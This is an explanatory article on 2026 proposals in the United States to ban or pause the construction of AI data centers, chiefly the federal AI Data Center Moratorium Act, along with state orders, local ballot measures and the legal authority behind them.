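# Proposed bans on new AI computing capacity: their legal and economic effects

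## AI computing capacity and the proposals to stop its growth

Proposed bans on new AI computing capacity are bills, local ordinances and ballot measures, mostly in the United States, that would stop companies from building or enlarging the data centers that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. AI computing capacity, or compute, means the specialized chips available to train and run AI models, along with the power, cooling and buildings the chips need. Most of the proposals would impose a moratorium, which is a legal halt to an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The idea began in disputes over particular building sites, reached Congress in March 2026, and became an issue in that November's midterm elections. Congress has not voted on a moratorium, but in December it passed a law meant to speed up the construction of power lines, power plants and data centers.

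### Chips, power and buildings

A data center is a building full of computers. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, it typically contains rows of servers, data storage and networking equipment, along with the power and cooling systems that keep them running. In an AI data center, many of the servers carry chips, chiefly graphics processing units, designed to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A fast internal network lets thousands of these chips work on one problem. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment makes up a large part of the building. Companies that build very large data centers for their own cloud and AI services, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers.

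AI developers use data centers for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips run text or images through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests, and continues for as long as the model is in use. A common approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while inference takes two per parameter for each token processed. Under that approximation, inference has used more computation than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. A limit on data centers therefore affects both the development of new models and the use of existing ones.

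Developers and regulators state the size of a site in megawatts (MW), the most electrical power it can draw at one moment; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Floor area would be a poor guide, since two buildings of the same size can hold very different numbers of chips. Power converts into chips by simple division:

number of chips ≈ power of the site ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers, network and cooling

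Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers above 25 MW while the developer Prologis was working on a 250 MW one, and Prologis has sued (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, a round figure for illustration, a 25 MW site has room for about 12,500 chips and a 250 MW site for about 125,000. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Associated Press report in AM 590 The Answer's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt across the year, so such a data center draws somewhat more than 100 MW. Data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expected their share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA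 bill means for data centers*).

AI chips need sites with electrical power, and these sites are scarcer than the chips. According to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, power is the biggest obstacle to bringing AI infrastructure into service. A government can therefore limit the number of chips in operation by withholding building permits or grid connections, without regulating chips or software.

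Limits on buildings or power only loosely limit computing capacity, though. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so an operator can gain compute by replacing old chips in the same building, with the same power supply. A ban on new buildings would still allow this unless it also covered upgrades. A limit in megawatts also doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. In March 2026, Ohio's attorney general cleared signature gathering for a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit any data center for digital data processing above 25 MW. That wording would also cover a large site for video streaming or bank records.

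### Five kinds of proposal

The main example of a proposed national construction ban is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of 2026 (S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House). It would stop the construction of new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress enacts safeguards on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

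A state permit freeze withholds approvals that the state controls, and it applies only within that state. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia endorsed one in August 2026, after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data center. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that the state would lift the freeze only for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, do not pollute, and involve no nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. Such a freeze would be lifted one project at a time and might never end entirely. Lawmakers in other states, including New York and Maine, have also considered freezes. In March 2026, Sanders's office said 12 states had moratorium proposals, while Sherwood News' *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill* (2026) cited the National Conference of State Legislatures for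 at least 11.

Local moratoriums are the most common kind. A city or county uses its power over land use to stop accepting or approving data center projects, often while it writes new zoning rules. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) reports that more than 100 communities had done so by March 2026. People often use "moratorium" for local rules that are not pauses, such as permanent bans, size limits, and requirements that voters approve a project first. The difference matters to a developer, who can wait out a pause but has to redesign or move a project to avoid a size limit such as 25 MW.

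Besides banning construction, the federal moratorium bill would bar American companies from exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. This export condition is meant to prevent leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to a place where the restriction does not apply. Sanders's office presents the condition as a way to end a global race to automate jobs and build dangerous AI.

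Under an internationally agreed cap on compute, governments would limit either each country's total or the size of any single training run, and would check one another's compliance. This is the least developed of the five proposals. The federal bill would press other countries to pass similar laws but would not set a common quantity. The closest its sponsors come to proposing a joint limit is citing two AI executives. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both men were supporting a joint limit, and a ban by one country alone would not meet either man's condition.

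Supporters of these measures have different reasons for wanting them. *Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the federal bill, cites Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It also cites warnings of catastrophe from within the industry, including Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon." Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objects that data centers raise families' electricity bills, and Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine blames them for polluting air and water. Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that local control was also a theme of the November votes, with residents wanting a say in what companies build near them.

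### From local disputes to Congress

Early in 2026, opponents mostly petitioned against particular data center sites. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a 2,615-acre data center zone needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge it, and election officials accepted 21,029. Petitioners in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not put a data center's tax incentives to a vote, according to Ballotpedia.

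On April 7, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a planned Vantage Data Centers campus, decided by 2,710 votes to 1,371 that the city must get their approval before creating a special tax district for a project worth $10 million or more. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. The measure gave residents a veto over a common form of subsidy but did not prohibit data centers. Monterey Park, California, went further in June and voted for a permanent ban. In Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, the mayor celebrated the result as a landslide.

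Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate bill on March 25 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that Congress should enact a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). His statement, made during a debate on more modest data center bills, surprised colleagues. His support mattered more than another cosponsor's would have because the House bill went first to his committee. But Siegel and Portuondo (2026),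 in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, found little enthusiasm among other Democrats a week later, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided endorsing it. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) listed 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and the bill was still in committee.

A data center bill that imposed no moratorium also failed to advance in the Senate on September 30. The vote was 57–43 in favor, and the bill needed 60 votes, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026).

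On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed projects, according to Giella, citing Ballotpedia. Among Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In Trenton, about 80 percent voted to limit data centers.

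Questions like these reach the ballot mainly in places where a project is already in dispute, so the result of 40 out of 41 is not equivalent to a national poll. Some of the 41 were also only advisory. In Ohio, where opinion was measured more broadly, 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. The issue also figured in Ohio's Senate race. The Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, after calling him "the face of data centers," even though Husted had sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment that their sites require.

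A week after the vote, Hawley listed a moratorium among the things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to a Washington Examiner article reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. His version has a much narrower purpose than the Sanders bill. His spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress guarantees taxpayers that their rates will not rise, a condition Congress could meet without passing any law on AI safety or employment.

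House Democrats held their own event outside the Capitol on November 17, hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch. Their party had just won a landslide majority in the House and taken control of the Senate. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, demanded a nationwide moratorium, as did Pingree and two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) notes that Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. The Rules Committee largely decides which bills reach the House floor and on what terms, so McGovern's support could matter more in the new Congress.

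The outgoing Congress instead passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, shortens the time for environmental challenges, and limits who can sue. The Senate passed it two days after the event by 62 votes to 33, with Hawley one of two Republicans against. The House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176; most House Democrats voted no, but 46 voted yes. President Trump signed the act on December 3, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that the White House expects the law to enable more data centers. The law also addresses the complaint about electricity bills by directing federal regulators to make large data centers cover the cost of their power and of the grid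 upgrades they need.

The federal moratorium bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

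## What the federal bill prohibits and what would end the ban

Section 3 of the federal moratorium bill defines an AI data center, bans construction and upgrading at every site that fits the definition, and lists what Congress must do before work can resume. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), sets no end date and allows no exemptions, not even for hospitals, universities or the military.

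H.R. 9442, the House version of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same wording as the Senate version in section 3 and in section 4, which restricts exports. The two versions differ only in the lines that name the chamber, the sponsor and the committee. Both put Elon Musk's wealth at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction," although the House version was introduced three months after the Senate's. According to U.S. Congress records, the House sent its version to the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate sent its own to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

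### What counts as an AI data center

The definition groups all buildings, equipment and other stationary items on one site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites," if the same company or companies under common control own or operate them. A developer therefore could not get under a size limit by dividing a campus between two subsidiaries. Two unrelated companies with buildings on neighboring lots would normally count separately, while a building that rents space to many tenants would count as one site. The bill does not define "otherwise connected," which might mean sites that share a substation or might also cover distant buildings linked by fiber-optic cable.

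The site must then meet either a use test or a capacity test. The use test covers sites "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale." That includes both training and inference, and there is no minimum size in megawatts. The capacity test covers sites above 20 MW, whatever they run, if their design or equipment includes at least one of two features. One is the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers. The other is liquid cooling, meaning a system that carries liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware. In short:

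AI data center = connected site under common control, and (AI at scale, or (more than 20 MW, and (20-kilowatt racks or liquid cooling)))

At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 20 kilowatts is enough for ten chips. Racks for storage or ordinary web services usually need less than 20 kilowatts. A rack of current AI chips can draw 100 kilowatts or more, which is why AI sites use liquid cooling. An inspector could apply the capacity test using a site's electrical and cooling plans, without knowing what software the site runs. The test would also cover some sites unrelated to AI, such as a very large supercomputer for weather forecasting.

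*Resolved*, an essay for student debaters, concludes that the definition covers essentially every modern AI training facility and exempts ordinary corporate computing. That is a fair description of the capacity test, but the use test could cover more because it does not require AI to be a site's main purpose. For example, a bank that screens millions of payments a day with an AI model might count as operating it at scale, even in an otherwise ordinary data center.

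Some accounts reduce the bill's definition to a plain 20 MW threshold. Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a halt at data centers that need 20 MW or more. Oladimeji (2026), in the trade press, reported that the bill applies to AI facilities above 20 MW. Both omit the use test, which could cover much smaller sites. Troutman also omits the rack and cooling requirement, and so wrongly suggests that the bill covers every large data center. New York's Senate Bill 9144 does use a plain threshold and would stop state and local permits for any data center capable of using 20 MW or more (Troutman, 2026).

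### Four test cases

Four hypothetical sites show where the definition is clear and where it is not. The half-built campus and the existing AI site both use liquid cooling.

| Site | Use test | Capacity test | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW site that runs a chatbot | Depends on "at scale" | Not met: too small | Uncertain |
| 30 MW air-cooled storage site with 8-kilowatt racks | Not met, unless it stores data for AI at scale | Not met: lacks the listed equipment | Probably none |
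| 200 MW AI campus, half built | Unclear for the unfinished half | Met | Remaining construction stops |
| Existing 60 MW AI site replacing old chips | Probably met | Met | Depends on "upgrading" |

Whether the bill covers the chatbot site depends entirely on the words "at scale," which the bill does not define. Courts usually give an undefined term its ordinary meaning. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 15 MW can power about 7,500 chips, and a judge could reasonably call that operating a model at scale. The owner could reply that hyperscalers run sites more than ten times as large, and that "at scale" must exclude something or Congress would have left the phrase out. The bill does not specify whether scale refers to the number of chips, the number of users or the size of the model.

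If the chatbot site has not been built yet, its developer could also argue that the use test does not apply, because the test covers only buildings that "are used" for AI. Read literally, the test would never stop anyone from building a small site, and would only prevent upgrades once the site was running. A court might reject this reading because the ban expressly applies to "new" AI data centers. The capacity test avoids the problem by covering sites "designed" for dense racks or liquid cooling.

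The storage site exceeds 20 MW but has neither kind of equipment. Many air-cooled buildings use chilled water to cool the air, but the bill counts this as liquid cooling only if the liquid reaches the hardware itself. If the owner later wired even one rack for 20 kilowatts, the whole site could fall under the definition, because the bill refers to "a single server rack." New York's bill would stop permits for this storage site but not for the 15 MW chatbot site, roughly the reverse of the federal bill's likely effect.

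The 200 MW campus is the easiest case because it is ten times the size limit and its design includes liquid cooling. The capacity test therefore covers it before anyone installs a chip.

The existing AI site clearly falls within the definition, but the bill does not define "upgrading." In ordinary speech, replacing old chips with faster ones is an upgrade, and the bill supports that reading by counting equipment and server racks as parts of the data center. The owner could argue that chips are replaceable components, and that upgrading a data center means enlarging it or its power supply. A press release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez fits the owner's reading better, since it describes the bill as a ban on new data centers and on the "expansion" of existing ones. But a court would give more weight to the bill's text.

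Suppose new chips do three times as many calculations per watt as the old ones. If replacing chips does not count as upgrading, the 60 MW site could triple its computing capacity without adding power or floor space. If it does count, the site could at most keep its current capacity, and would slowly lose some as chips failed and identical replacements went out of production.

The bill authorizes the Secretary of Energy to inspect sites and demand information, but it does not expressly authorize the secretary to define "at scale" or "upgrading." Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Courts would therefore probably decide what the terms mean, unless Congress defined them before passing the bill.

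### What stops and what keeps running

From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means that developers who had already broken ground would have to stop too, even with every permit in hand or only a few weeks of work left. Troutman advises developers to consider whether a moratorium would halt projects in progress, and who would then pay for idle workers, equipment storage and longer insurance.

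Legislators can exempt existing projects from a pause. In Oldham County, Kentucky, an early draft of a moratorium exempted permit applications already filed. The county removed the exemption before adopting the ordinance, and a developer that had applied to build a 100 MW site gave up the project, according to Troutman.

The federal bill does not prohibit operating a data center. Finished sites could continue to train and run models on the chips they already have, so the ban would limit the growth of computing capacity without immediately reducing it. If half the buildings on the 200 MW campus were already running, they could stay on while work on the others stopped. A finished but empty building might have to stay empty, because the definition includes equipment and server racks, and installing them would probably count as construction. Ordinary repairs are not construction or upgrading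 in the usual sense of those words, but the bill does not mention repairs.

The bill's operative clause, which would have legal force, covers "new or existing" AI data centers. The effect on existing sites is easy to miss because the bill's official title mentions only "new data centers," and *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, describes a halt to the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects."

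### The conditions for ending the ban

Work could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to "ensure" the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release. The review must ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity."
- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and a way of sharing AI companies' wealth with the American people.
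- Any AI data center that a company builds or upgrades after the ban meets five conditions:
  - It does not increase consumers' electricity or utility bills.
  - It does not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
  - The communities it would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
  - It receives no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation.
  - It creates union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms of work on a project.

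One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Meeting every other condition would not be enough.

Anyone could check some of the conditions by reading the new laws. For example, they could see whether a law requires federal approval before an AI product is released, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Congress could also require union labor standards or give affected communities a vote, but it would have to decide whether the affected community is a town, a county or everyone on the same power grid.

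The subsidy condition is also fairly easy to check, once Congress has decided what counts as a subsidy. Meeting it would change current practice a great deal, since Troutman counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers. Virginia exempts qualifying operators from sales tax on computer equipment and software. Congress would have to prevent new AI data centers from receiving such benefits, even where state legislatures wanted to offer them.

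The condition on electricity bills is much harder to test. Someone would have to estimate what consumers' bills would have been without the data center, and separate its effect from those of fuel prices, storms and other new customers. Even a data center that pays for all its own power and grid upgrades can raise the market price of electricity by adding to demand.

The environmental condition may be impossible to meet if read literally. Making concrete and steel releases carbon dioxide, and almost any large building does some harm to the land around it. A later Congress could set limits on emissions, water use and noise, and declare that a site within those limits does no harm. The bill contains no guidance on what those limits should be.

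The job condition could require Congress either to adopt policies meant to prevent displacement or to adopt policies that actually prevent it. A retraining program might satisfy the first reading. Under the second, no law could guarantee the result in advance, and the evidence might take years to collect. The wealth-sharing condition sets no minimum amount, so either a small tax on AI companies or public ownership of much of their stock could arguably meet it.

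*Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, makes the list look longer than it is. In the summary, the required legislation "must include, but is not limited to" the listed items, among them public reporting on data centers. The bill has no such open-ended wording, and its reporting duty is separate from the list and would begin when the ban did.

The bill does not name anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met, require an official to certify them, or set a deadline for a decision. In practice Congress would decide, because only Congress could pass the clause that ends the ban. If it passed every law on the list but left out that clause, the ban would continue. If it passed the clause without fully meeting the conditions, opponents might ask a court to keep the ban in force, but the rule that one Congress cannot bind the next would count against them.

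### How a later Congress could end the ban without meeting the conditions

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that "statutes enacted by one Congress cannot bind a later Congress." A later Congress may repeal the earlier law, change it or make an exception to it, because both laws have the same rank under the Constitution. A future Congress could therefore repeal section 3 in a single sentence and allow construction to resume, without creating an AI approval system or sharing any wealth.

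*Dorsey* also bears on the requirement that a later law end the moratorium "expressly." An 1871 statute preserves old criminal penalties unless a new law expressly provides otherwise. In 2010 Congress reduced the minimum sentences for crack cocaine offenses but did not expressly apply the lower minimums to people who had already committed their crimes. Corey Hill, who sold 53 grams in 2007 and was sentenced after the new law took effect, received ten years, although the new minimum was five. The Court held that the lower minimums applied to people sentenced after the law took effect, because Congress may show its intention "either expressly or by implication as it chooses." By the same reasoning, a law that plainly required building certain AI data centers could override the moratorium for those sites without mentioning it.

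Courts disagree on how far this reasoning goes. *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, examines a dispute over a 2009 law on government records. That law required any later statute that kept records secret to cite it. Congress then passed spending bills that restricted the release of gun-tracing data without citing the 2009 law. In December 2020, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these restrictions did not qualify for the secrecy exemption, and later that month the Second Circuit held that they did. The post defends citation requirements because they help courts reconcile laws and leave a simple majority free to change them.

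The disagreement matters for the moratorium only if a later law is unclear about whether it ends the ban. An outright repeal would end it under either court's approach. A spending bill that only funded AI data centers on federal land might not, because courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending bill has implicitly repealed another law.

Some scholars reject the rule itself. *Legislative Entrenchment*, a law article, argues that legislatures should be free to bind their successors within the limits of the Constitution. It argues that binding laws are no more objectionable than expiry dates or conditional legislation, which also shape what later legislatures can do. The article is arguing for a change in the law, and courts would still follow *Dorsey*.

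Congress is free to repeal a law, but repeal may still be difficult. In 2011 Congress set limits on federal spending for the next ten years, with automatic cuts if spending exceeded them. Later Congresses resented the limits, according to *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018), and raised them several times. Each change needed a new law, and the old limits applied until it passed. The moratorium would likewise continue unless Congress passed a law to end it.

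The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the bill "a reasonable pause." *Resolved* describes it as something between a pause of several years and a conditional ban, and compares it to state bans on new nuclear plants. California's ban forbids building new plants until the federal government has a solution for nuclear waste, a condition that has not been met for decades. Ending the federal moratorium would take a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Forty-one senators could therefore usually keep the ban in force, even if most members of both chambers wanted to end it.

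## Who has the legal power to stop construction

The federal moratorium bill would have Congress make a decision that now belongs mainly to states, counties and cities. *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which researches policy for Congress, describes land use, permits and construction as largely state and local matters, though some federal requirements may apply. The agency's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that a data center uses a lot of energy but occupies a single, limited site, which typically puts it under state and local control.

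States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. A state legislature can therefore ban a type of building without naming a specific source of authority, but Congress has to name one. Cities and counties have only the authority their state gives them.

### Congress

A Congressional Research Service report of September 3, 2026, identified three powers Congress could use to regulate data centers: the powers to regulate commerce, to tax and to spend. An outright ban would need the commerce power, which, according to a summary by the congressional news site Legis1, would let Congress directly control the design, siting, construction and operation of data centers.

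The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the things that carry it (its "instrumentalities"), and local economic activities that, taken together, substantially affect it. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel and an instrumentality, and much of the internet runs on data centers. But no court has decided whether data centers fall into any of these categories. Many of the internet rulings come from criminal law, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet* (2025), and punishing online fraud is quite different from forbidding a company to construct a building.

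The third category may give Congress a stronger basis for a ban. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. An AI data center is a commercial project that buys chips from abroad and serves customers across the country, so its link to interstate commerce is much easier to show. The Court has also limited the commerce power. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity, and in 2012 it held that Congress cannot use the commerce power to force people to buy health insurance. Neither limit seems to apply to a law that forbids companies to build data centers.

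Analysts still see some legal risk. According to Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers wants to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, they consider it untested whether federal authority over data centers is unlimited. A large AI campus probably falls well within that authority, but small sites are less certain. In a 2023 wetlands case, the Supreme Court held that a federal law must be very clearly worded to intrude on the states' traditional control of land. A developer with a 15 MW site could cite that case to argue that the moratorium bill's undefined phrase "at scale" should be read narrowly.

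Congress could also use taxes to discourage construction without forbidding it. Bills in the current Congress would tax the electricity that data centers consume, or withdraw tax benefits from AI data centers that do not meet environmental criteria or have no binding agreement with the local community.

Congress could use its spending power to offer states money on condition that they restrict data centers themselves. The condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and states must have a real choice to refuse. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states had no such choice when Congress threatened to withdraw all Medicaid funding from those that declined to expand the program. A more modest current proposal would require state regulators seeking certain Energy Department grants to certify that households and small businesses are not paying for data centers' electricity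 demand.

Congress can prohibit companies from building AI data centers, but it cannot order states to stop them. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, it cannot direct state legislators or executive officials to act or to refrain from acting, so it could not forbid counties to issue building permits for data centers. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2018, when it struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting. The Court said Congress could regulate betting itself but could not tell state legislatures what to enact.

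The federal moratorium bill does not violate the constitutional bar on ordering state and local governments to enforce federal law, because it bans construction directly and leaves inspections to the Secretary of Energy. A county could refuse to help enforce the ban and could keep issuing permits, although developers could not lawfully use them.

Congress can require states to consider a policy, as long as they remain free to reject it. In September 2026, the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

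### State governments

A state can stop construction through a law or, within limits, through an order from its governor. New York has tried both.

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed Assembly Bill A11560, which would freeze data center permits for 12 months (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Senate Bill 9144, discussed above, is a separate proposal. In early December, A11560 had still not reached Governor Kathy Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

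On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications to build or expand data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The order covers discretionary permits, which officials may refuse after weighing a project's effects. Applications that the department had already found complete can go ahead. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for grid connections in May 2026, of which more than 8 GW had joined the queue in 2025.

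The order relies on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Agencies normally study one project at a time, but under the order the Department of Public Service must prepare a single study of the whole industry, covering energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* points out that the order blocks reviews of individual projects in the meantime.

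The pause lasts until the department submits the final study and its findings. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) described a halt of up to a year, and Hochul has also spoken of about a year. But the order contains no deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes, so a late study would extend the pause.

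Facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the exemption covers quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, the state's own research computing consortium. The federal bill has no comparable exemptions.

Hochul could act alone because she was directing how a department she controls uses its existing powers. For the same reason, the order covers only that department's permits. It does not affect local approvals, and a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department can proceed. A later governor could withdraw the order without a vote.

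The legislature's bill would go further. It generally defines a data center as any facility with a peak demand of 1 MW or more, sets renewable energy and labor requirements for those of 5 MW or more, and classes sites of 20 MW or more as large. But unlike the order, it would exempt projects that had begun construction by its effective date. The order would hold up a project that had broken ground in June but still had an incomplete state application, even though the bill would exempt it.

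Maine's legislature also approved a statewide moratorium, which would have been the first in the country, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. Overriding a veto in Maine requires two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers by July. Only New York had a moratorium in force at that point, and it had one because its governor could impose it without a new law.

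Texas followed with a different method on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wants to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). New sites cannot connect until the review is finished (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*). The directive therefore withholds grid electricity but does not affect building permits. A developer with its own power plant might not need the connection.

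Texas has unusual freedom to do this because most of the state has its own grid, largely outside federal regulation. Elsewhere, authority is divided. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates grid connections, while states regulate data centers as electricity customers.

### Cities and counties

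*Moratorium Nation*, a working paper (Bommarito, 2026), identified at least 222 communities in 30 states that had adopted moratoriums by April 2026. The count includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, but data centers account for most of it. Of the 213 measures with a recorded date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Michigan had 34 communities with data center moratoriums and Georgia at least 24. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

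Whether a local government may adopt a moratorium depends first on how its state divides power. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, which limits local governments to powers the state has granted expressly or by necessary implication and powers essential to their purposes. Under home rule, a city may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. Ohio's constitution gives home rule to cities and villages but not to counties or townships, so the Ohio municipalities that banned data centers in November had a stronger claim to authority than a township would have had.

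Statutes in 13 states expressly authorize moratoriums. In other states, local officials have to argue that the power is implied, and courts disagree about whether it is. New York's attorney general concluded in 1989 that a reasonable moratorium is presumably valid while a municipality prepares a zoning plan. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

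| State | Local power to pause data centers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, after finding a "current and immediate threat" to public welfare | 45 days, extendable to two years in total |
| Minnesota | Yes, by statute | One year |
| Utah | Yes | Six months at first |
| Washington | Yes, by statute | Six months, or a year with a work plan |
| Pennsylvania | No, under a court ruling | None applies |
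| Virginia | No, under a court ruling | None applies |
| West Virginia | Removed by statute in 2025 | None applies |

Virginia's rule against local moratoriums dates from 1975, when its Supreme Court voided an emergency freeze on building applications in Fairfax County. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not impose a blanket moratorium, so it changed its zoning to require special approval for each new data center. This took longer than a moratorium would have, but it gave the county permanent power to approve or reject individual projects.

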